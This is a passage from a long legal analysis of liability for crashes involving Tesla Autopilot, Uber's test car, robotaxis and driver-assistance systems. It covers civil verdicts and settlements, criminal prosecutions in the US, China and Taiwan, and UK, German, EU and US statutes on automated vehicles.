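In *Benavides*, unlike the other cases, the people who were hurt had nothing to do with the car. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points this out and notes that Tesla has usually blamed the driver. Blaming the driver puts fault on the plaintiff when the driver sues, but only shifts part of the fault to someone else when a bystander sues. Jurors may also find it easier to say that a driver accepted the risk than that a woman standing beside a road did.

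Three verdicts are too few to show that this explains the different outcomes. The evidence had also changed. Both verdicts for Tesla came before the Autopilot recall of December 2023 and before NHTSA published its findings in April 2024. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* could cite those findings, though Tesla disputed whether the jury should hear about the recall. They also had data showing that Autopilot was on, whereas in *Molander* that was in doubt.

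Tesla has continued to settle cases since the verdict. In June 2026 it settled one in which a car using Full Self-Driving killed a pedestrian, and in September it settled *Mendoza*, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Genesis Mendoza Martinez was driving a Model S with Autopilot on a California interstate before dawn in February 2023 when the car hit a fire truck at about 70 mph. The truck was parked across the lane to protect the scene of an earlier accident. Mendoza Martinez died, and his brother Caleb was badly injured.

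In May 2025 the judge in that case, Vince Chhabria, had dismissed a claim that Tesla concealed facts but allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation over the name "Autopilot" and Musk's statements. The different result in *Benavides* makes sense, because in *Mendoza* the person those statements could have misled was the driver who died. The Chinese report says Chhabria's ruling prompted the settlement. But Tesla settled 16 months after the ruling, and by then it had also lost *Benavides*, which was probably at least as important.

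Reliance on a statement is harder to prove for a large group. In October 2026 another federal appeals court ruled that Tesla buyers who said the company had misled them about self-driving could no longer sue as a class. The buyers lacked proof that they had all seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The case concerned financial losses rather than injuries, and individual buyers can still sue.

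### Suits over driverless cars

The operator of a driverless car cannot share fault with a driver. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only a third of the compensation because the driver, McGee, was responsible for the rest. If a robotaxi had caused the same crash and its operator had borne all the fault, the operator would have owed the full $129 million, plus any punitive damages. An operator could still blame other road users, as Cruise blamed the Nissan's driver in San Francisco.

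*Nilsson v. General Motors*, filed in January 2018, was one of the first suits over a car driving itself. Oscar Nilsson was riding a motorcycle in San Francisco behind a Chevrolet Bolt that Cruise was testing with a safety operator at the wheel. The car began to change lanes, then moved back, and the two vehicles collided. Nilsson said the car had veered into him. Cruise reported to the state that he had been riding between lanes and had moved into the car's lane while the car was returning to the center.

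Nilsson claimed only negligence, though he could also have claimed a design defect, and said that the car itself had driven carelessly. General Motors admitted in its answer that the car had to use reasonable care, but denied that the car had failed to do so. The two sides settled within months, so no court ruled on whether a car can owe a duty of care or who actually owes it.

Nilsson's approach has practical advantages for an injured person. A design claim needs experts who can examine the software and propose a better version, which can cost more than the damages for a broken wrist. A negligence claim of this kind compares the car's driving with what a careful driver would have done, and jurors can judge that from a video. The approach also suits claims against a company that owns, maintains and dispatches its cars. But negligence is a fault of people and companies, so if the company tested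 the car thoroughly and had no reason to expect the maneuver, it will argue that it was careful even though the car drove badly.

Later cases have not resolved the point. Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe in 2018, and the company settled with her relatives less than two weeks later. Cruise settled with the woman its car had dragged in San Francisco, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million, far more than the fines it paid for misleading the authorities. The payment may reflect Cruise's conduct after the crash as well as the woman's injuries, because an admission that it had withheld the worst part of the video would have damaged its case before a jury.

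Some newer claims involve things a human taxi driver does besides driving. In 2025 the cyclist Jenifer Hanki sued Waymo in San Francisco, alleging that one of its cars had stopped in a position that blocked the bike lane, that a passenger had opened a door into her path, and that the car's feature for warning passengers about approaching cyclists had not worked. The passenger could be blamed, but Waymo chose where the car would stop and told the public that it would help passengers get out safely. A log showing that the car had detected the bicycle would hurt Waymo's defense, as evidence that a Tesla had detected the Tahoe hurt Tesla's.

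California requires anyone who carries passengers for payment to use the utmost care, a stricter standard than the reasonable care that drivers owe to other road users. A passenger could argue that this applies to a robotaxi company just as it does to a bus company. But passengers, unlike cyclists or pedestrians, may have agreed to private arbitration when they accepted an app's terms, in which case their claims might never produce a public ruling.

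Serious claims are also rare. Swiss Re's study of Waymo found only two bodily-injury claims in 25.3 million driverless miles. There will be more claims as more driverless cars take to the road, but courts may take years to decide enough of them to show a pattern.

### Why settlements leave little precedent

A settlement is a contract in which the injured person gives up the claim for money. The company usually admits nothing, the terms are usually secret, and no judge or jury decides who was at fault. The next injured person does not learn what the claim was worth or what the company's documents contained, and may have to fight for the same documents.

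Verdicts are public, but they do not bind other courts. Another jury could hear the same evidence about Autopilot and find for Tesla. Judge Bloom's order explains the law in detail, so other judges may find it persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. Only appeals courts create binding precedent, and a case reaches one only if the parties litigate for years without settling. The family in *Benavides* sued five years ago, and the appeal is still pending.

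Companies that expect many similar claims have an extra reason to settle the strong ones, because losing one can make the others more expensive. Suppose an injured person has a 40 percent chance of winning $30 million, which makes the claim worth $12 million on average. The company faces 20 similar claims, and an appeals court ruling against it would add $2 million to the value of each, or $40 million in total. If losing this case carried a one-in-four chance of such a ruling, the overall chance of the ruling would be 10 percent, adding $4 million to the company's expected loss. The company should then be willing to pay up to $16 million, plus what it would save in legal fees. The injured person gains nothing from a precedent that helps strangers and will probably accept anything comfortably above $12 million.

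The claims that go to trial are therefore a poor sample of all claims. A company is more likely to go to trial if the driver had been drinking or if nobody can prove the system was on, as in *Molander*. Its wins in such cases are weak evidence about the claims it settled. *Benavides* may be unrepresentative in the opposite direction, since few cases will involve a driver with 23 recorded lockouts.

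Pretrial rulings are the main exception. *Mendoza* ended in a confidential settlement, but other lawyers can still cite Judge Chhabria's decision that Musk's statements could support a fraud claim. *Banner* has had more influence than most verdicts, although it decided only whether a family could ask for punitive damages.

Tesla and the *Benavides* plaintiffs could still settle before the Eleventh Circuit rules. Judge Bloom's orders would probably stand, because the Supreme Court held in *U.S. Bancorp v. Bonner Mall* (1994) that courts should not ordinarily vacate a judgment just because the parties have settled. But a settlement would leave no appellate ruling on whether a carmaker is liable for letting drivers use its system on roads it was not designed for, and later plaintiffs would have to argue that question again in a trial court.

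## Criminal cases against drivers, test operators and companies

In the civil case over the Key Largo crash, the Miami jury assigned 67 percent of the blame to the driver and the rest to Tesla. Criminal courts do not divide guilt this way, and a fault in the car helps a driver charged with an offense only if it undermines something the prosecutor has to prove.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

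Most serious crimes require both a wrongful act, or *actus reus*, and a guilty mind, or *mens rea* (Singh and Singh, 2025, *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*). If someone is accused of failing to do something, such as brake, the prosecutor must also show that the law required them to do it. In a homicide case, the act or failure must have caused the death. The prosecutor must prove all of this beyond reasonable doubt.

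Criminal law distinguishes between degrees of fault. Criminal or gross negligence is a serious departure from reasonable care, such as failing to notice a danger that almost anyone would have noticed. A reckless driver knows about the danger and takes the risk anyway. If the car had warned the commuter four times in ten minutes to look up, a prosecutor could use the maker's log of those warnings to argue recklessness.

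As in civil law, a second cause is not normally a defense. If the van driver had died, the commuter could be guilty of causing the death even if a design defect had contributed.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat as the safety operator. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software classified Herzberg in the last six seconds before the crash.

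| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the next lane by turns | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
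| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software changed an object's label, it discarded its record of where the object had been, so it treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects. It never labeled her a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

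Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When the delay ended, the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, and the system was designed not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The system reported no sensor or system failures, so these shortcomings were performance limitations rather than malfunctions.

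The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was on. The two companies said that the radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and agreed with Volvo which system would have priority, so the conflict was evidently fixable.

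Vasquez looked down toward the bottom of the center console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted about five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and the car's speed and distance support this. When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. Hard braking would have stopped it in roughly 70 feet. The operator therefore had about four seconds to react, longer than the average reaction time of 2.7 seconds in the takeover experiments.

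Uber's testing division had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. In the fall of 2017, it had removed the second operator from each car, which let it put more cars on the road. It could check on operators through cabin cameras but rarely did. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them violating its phone ban. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez.

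The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all of them to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

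### Why Vasquez faced charges and Uber did not

Maricopa County's prosecutors had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they sent the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 Yavapai's county attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that the office did not explain its decision. The decision came eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture.

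The law on corporate crime may partly explain why Uber was not charged. For serious offenses, many American states require proof that a senior manager took part in the crime or recklessly tolerated it, or that the company broke a specific legal duty. Arizona had almost no rules for testing with an operator on board, so Uber had few specific duties to break. Removing the second operator was a management decision, but a prosecutor would have had to prove that managers knew it created a grave danger. The 18 phone violations by its operators would have helped the prosecution, but Uber would have answered that it dismissed nine of those operators and retrained the other nine.

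Polk also thought the crash video probably misrepresented what had happened, and asked for an expert to work out what Vasquez could have seen. NTSB investigators who visited the road at night found the visibility considerably better than in the video.

In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. Prosecutors alleged that she had been watching the television show "The Voice", and records showed that her account had streamed a show throughout the trip. Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), replied in *Demand For Dismissal* that she had only been listening to the show on her personal phone, which lay on the passenger seat, and that Uber allowed this. They said she had been looking at her work phone because Uber required her to monitor messages on it.

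Vasquez had given the NTSB a different account. She said her personal phone was in her purse, the company phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet's data showed she had not touched it near the time of the crash, but neither account was tested at trial.

In every account, the operator was looking away from the road, but the reason affects whether she had the mental state required for the crime. Her conduct is harder to call a gross departure from reasonable care if she was reading messages from headquarters, a task Uber had assigned, than if she was ignoring her job to watch television. Having assigned that task would also count against Uber.

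In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the judge that she "had one job and one job only", while her lawyer argued that Uber had made such a crash inevitable by putting her in the car alone. In Arizona, endangerment requires recklessness, which is more blameworthy than the negligence required for negligent homicide, but it does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. Her plea therefore did not settle how far she had caused this one.

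### Autopilot in Gardena

On December 29, 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter in October 2021. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that this appeared to be the first American felony case over a fatal crash in which the driver was using partial automation. A Tesla engineer testified that nobody had applied the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

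Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. He could have received more than seven years in prison. In June 2023 a judge gave him probation, with 90 days of house arrest and community service. The probation was for two years, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*. That December the court ordered him to pay more than $23,000 in restitution, the same day Tesla's Autopilot recall became public, according to Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023).

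Because Riad did not go to trial, no jury decided whether relying on Autopilot made his negligence more or less serious. Donald Slavik, a lawyer for the Alcazar Lopez family, told Fortune that restricting Autopilot to controlled-access highways would probably have prevented the crash. That restriction would have helped only if the car had warned Riad early enough, because it left the freeway so fast. The Katy driver, who told paramedics that the car was on "Autopilot", according to Reuters, could make a similar argument to a jury if his manslaughter case goes to trial.

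### Drivers in China and Taiwan

In China, driving with more than 80 mg of alcohol per 100 ml of blood is a crime even if nobody gets hurt. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published a "guiding case" rejecting the argument that the car is driving when a drunk driver falls asleep with driver assistance on. Courts at all levels must refer to the main points of a guiding case when deciding similar cases, according to The ECLR Hub (2023).

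The defendant, Wang, a man in Zhejiang province, had been drinking. He fitted a device that imitated a grip on the steering wheel, switched on assisted driving, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The car stopped near his destination and blocked the road. He received a month and 15 days of detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan, about $580 (Xinhua, *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech*, 2026). The court said that people who activate assisted driving "still perform the driving task" (Cao, *China sees drop in traffic cases in 2025, clarifies driver liability*, 2026). Someone who uses an unauthorized device to defeat the monitoring remains the driver even from another seat.

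Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) describes the ruling as covering every system short of full autonomy, but the case involved a Level 2 system. The user of a Level 3 car could therefore reasonably argue that the ruling does not apply to them.

Chinese courts have sentenced other sleeping drivers in much the same way. In a Jiangsu case, a driver named Duan slept for more than 100 kilometers before his car stopped in a highway lane, causing a collision that injured several people. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that he received the same detention and fine as Wang. A Wuhan driver whose blood alcohol was more than twice Duan's, and whose car stopped at an intersection, received the same detention and a fine of 3,000 yuan, according to News18a. Three cases are too few to show a policy, but these courts seem to have punished the decision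 to drive drunk without reducing the penalty because of the technology.

A driver named Qiu believed that driver assistance would get him home safely after he had been drinking, and he fell asleep on an expressway. The car stopped itself when he did not respond, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The system may have prevented a crash and saved lives, but Qiu might have hired a driver if he had not had it.

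The district court in Hsinchu, Taiwan (臺灣新竹地方法院, 2025) convicted a driver for ordinary carelessness after she switched on driver assistance on a freeway and hit a car that was braking for a queue. One person in that car had a bruised neck and another had a mild concussion. The court found that she should have watched the traffic and kept a safe distance. She admitted the offense and received 50 days of detention, which she could convert into a fine of 50,000 Taiwan dollars. Taiwan treats negligent injury as a crime, so the prosecutor did not have to prove gross negligence. In much of the United States, the same crash would probably lead to a traffic ticket and an insurance claim.

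### When "the car was driving" could be a defense

Vasquez, Riad and Wang blamed the automation but were still convicted. Courts have been more receptive when an ordinary part failed, and some courts outside Kansas have excused drivers whose brakes or throttle suddenly failed. In *State v. Baker* (1977), a Kansas appeals court distinguished those cases from that of a driver who said that a stuck cruise control had taken him to 77 mph in a 55 mph zone. It upheld his speeding conviction because he had voluntarily given the device partial control of the car.

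Koua Fong Lee, a driver in Minnesota, was serving eight years in prison for a 2006 crash in which his Toyota Camry sped up an exit ramp and killed three people. He had always said that he was pressing the brake. After Toyota recalled newer models, owners of similar Camrys described the same problem. In 2010 a judge ordered a new trial, the prosecutor dropped the case, and Lee went free.

With a Level 2 system, the defense could work if even an attentive driver could not have prevented the crash. For example, a driver would have done nothing wrong if the car swerved into oncoming traffic on a straight road and crashed half a second later, and the data showed that the driver was watching the road. The 21 test-track drivers who hit an obstacle while looking straight at it are a harder case. They could have braked, but a prosecutor would struggle to show gross negligence when more than a quarter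 of the participants made the same mistake.

A Level 3 user has a stronger argument, because the system is supposed to watch the road. *论智能辅助场景下交通事故的刑事责任*, a Chinese article on criminal liability and assisted driving, proposes that courts first decide what a driver may reasonably rely on the system to do, and then whether the driver broke a duty to take over. The legal scholar 皮 goes further in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*. He argues that when a car is driving itself, a person who does not take over, or who takes over but can no longer change the outcome, has not committed the traffic-crash offense unless a statute provides otherwise.

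In the earlier example of a Level 3 car approaching a stationary truck, a user who took six seconds to respond to the seven-second warning would still hit the truck. That response is slow but not obviously criminal. The defense would be much weaker if the user had been drunk or had ignored the warning altogether. In either case, the defendant only has to raise a reasonable doubt, but the manufacturer will often hold the data that could raise it.

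### Driverless cars, companies and remote staff

If a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel kills someone, there is no driver to charge. Singh and Singh summarize three models that the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed for crimes involving AI. The first treats the system as a tool of the person who used it. The second holds developers or users liable if the crime was a natural and probable consequence of what they did. The third would make a sufficiently autonomous system guilty in its own right. It is hard to see what convicting a car would achieve, since it has no money to pay a fine and prison would not punish it.

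Prosecutors would more realistically charge the company, and would have to prove what its people knew or neglected. Suppose engineers tell a manager on Monday that the company's cars are passing stopped school buses, and the manager keeps the fleet running until an update is ready on Friday. On Wednesday a car kills a child. The record of that warning would be strong evidence of recklessness. If nobody had read the reports of the problem, the company would look more careless, but the prosecutor could prove only negligence, so a law that punishes companies only for dangers they knew about gives them a reason not to look for problems.

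Design decisions are especially difficult to prosecute. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the deaths of three young women in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire after a rear-end collision. Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removes one obstacle, the need to prove an individual guilty. A company can be convicted if its senior management organized its activities in a grossly negligent way. Lying is easier to prove, which may be why Cruise's criminal fine was for a false report and not for the pedestrian's injuries.

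The two Chinese articles suggest different solutions. *论智能辅助场景下交通事故的刑事责任* would apply existing offenses of negligently causing death or serious injury to makers and AI suppliers, but would use the technology of the time to judge what they could have foreseen. It would narrow the companies' liability when the driver was also negligent. 皮 thinks the existing offenses do not fit and proposes a new one for makers that refuse to carry out their safety duties in serious circumstances. A prosecutor could then rely on the refusal instead of proving that someone had foreseen a particular crash.

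Remote staff are easier to identify than a negligent design team. If the Waymo assistant in Michigan who misjudged the school bus's signals had caused a child's death in Texas, Texas could generally have prosecuted, because the death happened there. But one misjudgment looks like ordinary negligence, and a prosecutor would need something worse, such as an assistant who responded to the car without looking at the video. Evidence that the company gave each assistant too many cars or too little time would help the assistant's defense, and might be a better basis for charging the company.

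### Prosecuting the nearest human

Critics argue that these prosecutions hide design failures. Jurors can easily understand a video of a woman looking down, but they need an expert to explain a one-second braking delay. A guilty plea then ends the case before anyone has to defend the design in court. Prosecutors charged Vasquez and Riad with felonies, but not the companies that had decided how to supervise them. This is the most serious form of the "moral crumple zone", because the human receives a criminal record as well as the blame.

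The argument for holding Vasquez and Riad responsible is that both had a duty to act and a real chance to do so. Vasquez was paid to watch the road, had at least three weeks of training and had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023), sees merit on both sides of Riad's case. In his view, people should answer for failing to control a two-ton vehicle, but there was no evidence that Riad meant to kill anyone. He adds that Tesla's engineers should arguably have known that drivers would come to trust the system too much.

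The reply is a better argument for charging Vasquez than for charging only her. She had about four seconds to save Herzberg, and a careful operator would probably have acted in that time. But Uber had assigned one person to a monotonous task that people are known to do badly, after catching other operators on their phones. Her guilt did not rule out the company's. Criminal courts do not divide blame between defendants, so prosecutors could have charged both if the evidence against Uber was strong enough.

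The NTSB published Uber's failures in detail, so the prosecution did not keep them secret. The company brought back the second operator, removed the braking delay and set up a safety department. However, the NTSB investigates only a small number of crashes. After most of the others, a trial may be the only time anyone outside the company examines the design, and if the driver pleads guilty, that examination won't happen unless the victims also sue.

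## Statutes that separate driver assistance from automated driving

Lawmakers in several countries have written separate rules for cars that do not need a human to watch the road. These rules move some of the responsibility from the person in the driver's seat to an insurer, an owner or a company.

Three versions of the commuter's crash, each of which leaves the van driver badly hurt, show how much depends on the category. In the first, the commuter is using Level 2 assistance and looking at a phone, as before. In the second, a Level 3 system issues a takeover request well before the car reaches the van, and the commuter ignores it. In the third, an empty robotaxi hits the van.

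### Britain's insurer-first rule

The UK's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while "driving itself", meaning that nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. The van driver would not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else liable to the van driver, such as the maker. The van driver does not have to wait for the two companies to resolve any dispute about the software, which may take years.

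The rule also helps the person in the driver's seat. A commuter who broke a leg in the second crash could claim from the car's own insurer, but would receive less if they had partly caused the accident. The person in charge gets nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when that was not appropriate.

A policy can also exclude injuries to an insured person who made prohibited changes to the software, or who failed to install an update that they knew or should have known was safety-critical. These exclusions do not apply to people who are not insured under the policy. If the commuter had skipped such an update, the insurer would still have to pay the van driver, but could then recover the money from the commuter as far as the policy allowed.

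None of this applies to the first crash, because the driver must monitor a Level 2 car. The van driver would claim against the commuter for negligence, and the commuter's compulsory insurance would pay. Negligence is easy to prove against a driver on a phone, so the 2018 rule, which matters most when nobody in the car did anything wrong, would add little.

The rule has not helped anyone so far. It covers only vehicles on an official government list, which was still empty in June 2026, according to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), writing for a British law firm.

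### Authorization and immunity in Britain

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) adds a system of government approval. To pass its "self-driving test", a vehicle must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The result depends on the place and circumstances, so a car could pass for motorways but not for towns.

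The government must assess safety using a statement of principles, which must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver in the crash statistics.

Every authorized vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company of good repute and sound finances that is responsible for keeping the vehicle up to the standard. This will probably be the carmaker or the software developer. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorization if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction. It can also demand information and interviews, and a company that gives false or misleading information in response commits an offense.

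Part 2 of the 2024 Act also changes who can be prosecuted. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to control the car while an authorized feature is driving it. A user-in-charge commits no offense arising from the way the car drives. If a Level 3 car ran a red light without first prompting the person behind the wheel to take over, the police could not charge that person, even if they had been reading.

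This immunity ends if the car has issued a "transition demand", the Act's term for a takeover request, and the time allowed for responding has run out. The Act calls for requirements that this time be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, but it does not fix a number of seconds. Under these requirements, the car must also keep driving safely in the meantime and handle the situation safely if nobody responds. If the car's breach of this last requirement results in an offense, the user stays immune.

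The commuter in the second crash might therefore escape prosecution despite having ignored the request, because a car that drives into a stationary van after getting no response has not coped safely. A prosecutor would have a better case if the car had met its requirements and hit the van anyway, for example because the van had only just swerved into the lane.

The accused must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no transition period had expired. Proving this will usually require the car's logs. An accused who argues that the car failed to cope needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecutor must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

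The immunity has several other limits:

- It covers how the car drives but not the condition or qualifications of the driver, so a drunk user-in-charge can still be convicted of drunk driving.
- It does not cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if the user has chosen to leave the car there.
- A user loses it by deliberately tampering with the car to make the feature work outside its authorized places and conditions.
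- A user who switches the feature on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state, perhaps with a smashed sensor, commits a separate offense, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if someone dies.

It is also an immunity from prosecution only, and does not decide who pays compensation.

For vehicles with nobody in charge, such as the robotaxi in the third crash, the Act provides for licensed operators with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight is an offense, again with a maximum of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the vehicle drove badly. A licensed company whose software error killed someone would not have committed this offense, but it would have to answer to the regulator and could be prosecuted for corporate manslaughter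 or for misleading the government about safety.

People outside the car can also be responsible. In England and Wales, someone who puts an obstacle on a road or interferes with a traffic sign can be imprisoned for up to 14 years if this causes an automated vehicle to commit an infraction that kills or seriously injures a person.

### What is in force in Britain

Most of this has yet to happen. The government cannot authorize any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles. The responsible minister, Lightwood (2026), told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the principles would come before it in 2027. CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

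Permits for passenger services came first, on May 15, 2026. A permit exempts a service from taxi, private hire and bus law and can cover trials of vehicles still in development. The government grants permits, but a service resembling a taxi also needs the local licensing authority's consent. An authority that does not respond within six weeks counts as having consented.

In London that authority is Transport for London (TfL). The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that TfL should grant the permits itself. The committee also doubts that safety findings from American cities will apply to London's more complex roads.

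A driverless trial could therefore begin before the liability rules are ready. Unless the government put the vehicles on the 2018 list, a pedestrian hit by one would have to prove negligence or a product defect.

### Germany's keeper, driver and technical supervisor

In all three crashes, German law holds the vehicle's "keeper", usually the owner, strictly liable, and the van driver can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. Only force majeure, an extraordinary outside event, excuses the keeper. Strict liability is capped at €5 million for all deaths and injuries in one accident, or €10 million if the accident resulted from the use of an automated driving function. The cap does not apply to a claimant who can prove negligence.

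The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. The commuter who was on the phone in the first crash could not show this.

Germany's Level 3 rules, which date from 2017, treat the person who switches the system on as the driver, even while the car is steering. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay when the car issues a takeover request, or when they notice, or obviously should notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. The commuter in the second crash broke this duty by ignoring the request and would probably be liable along with the keeper. Negligently injuring someone is also a crime in Germany, so a prosecutor could become involved.

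British law has no equivalent of Germany's duty to notice. If a Level 3 car that cannot handle thick fog enters it and does not prompt the driver to take over, a German driver who keeps reading has probably broken the law, whereas a British user-in-charge would generally remain immune. The German rule gives other road users some protection when the car's warning fails, but it is hard to apply to a driver whom the law allows to look away. A court would have to decide how thick the fog must be before a person reading a book should notice it.

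German law also deals with the shortage of evidence that American claimants face. A car with a Level 3 system must record the time and position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system has a fault. If the car is in an accident, these records must be retained for three years, and the keeper must arrange for people with a legal claim to receive them. The records show who was in control but not what the sensors detected, so they are more useful in a claim against the commuter than in one against the maker.

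A 2021 law allows Level 4 vehicles in approved areas under a "technical supervisor", a person who usually works remotely and can shut down the driving system and approve maneuvers. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously. When the vehicle meets a situation it cannot resolve within its rules, it must stop safely and propose a way to continue, which the supervisor assesses. The supervisor must also switch the system off when the vehicle signals the need, and contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped.

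If the remote assistant who misjudged the school bus's signals for Waymo had been a technical supervisor under German law, and a child had been hit, the vehicle's keeper would have been strictly liable. The supervisor could also have been liable, but only if the family proved negligence, because the presumption of fault applies only to drivers. The keeper's insurance must cover the supervisor, who would therefore probably not have had to pay personally.

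### The EU's new product liability rules

German traffic law determines whom the van driver can claim from first. Under European product liability law, the maker may have to pay in the end. A new product liability directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Cars placed on the market before then stay under the 1985 directive, although a software update that substantially changes one may bring it under the new directive.

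The new directive expressly treats software as a product, so the van driver could sue the company that wrote the driving software as well as the carmaker. Makers also stay liable for defects that arise after the sale if the cause is an update, or a missing update, within their control. This closes much of the gap in liability for systems that change or keep learning after they are sold.

Under the directive, claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively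 difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link was likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

The rule on obvious malfunctions resembles the American malfunction doctrine, but the rule on complexity has no close parallel there. In *Coates v. Ford*, the appeals court refused to infer a defect because experts could still inspect the product. Under the directive, a court might ease the burden of proof if the car survived the crash but its neural network was too complex to interpret.

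The directive also differs from Florida law on shared blame. If a defect and the commuter's carelessness both caused the first crash, the maker is liable to the van driver for the whole loss and must try to recover the commuter's share from the commuter. Under the European rule, Tesla would have owed all of the compensation in *Benavides* instead of a third, though it would probably not have faced punitive damages, which most European legal systems do not allow.

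The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people who sue for negligence instead of a product defect. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone who blames a robotaxi operator for poor maintenance must therefore rely on national negligence law.

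Member states must write the product liability directive into national law by December 9, 2026. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the state may owe compensation for the delay.

### American state laws

American states have mostly addressed the narrower question of who counts as the driver under traffic law. Florida treats an automated driving system as the operator while it is engaged, whether or not anyone is in the car. Texas treats the system's owner as the operator instead. Under Florida's rule, the police know that the passenger is not responsible, but it is less clear who is, because software cannot pay a fine.

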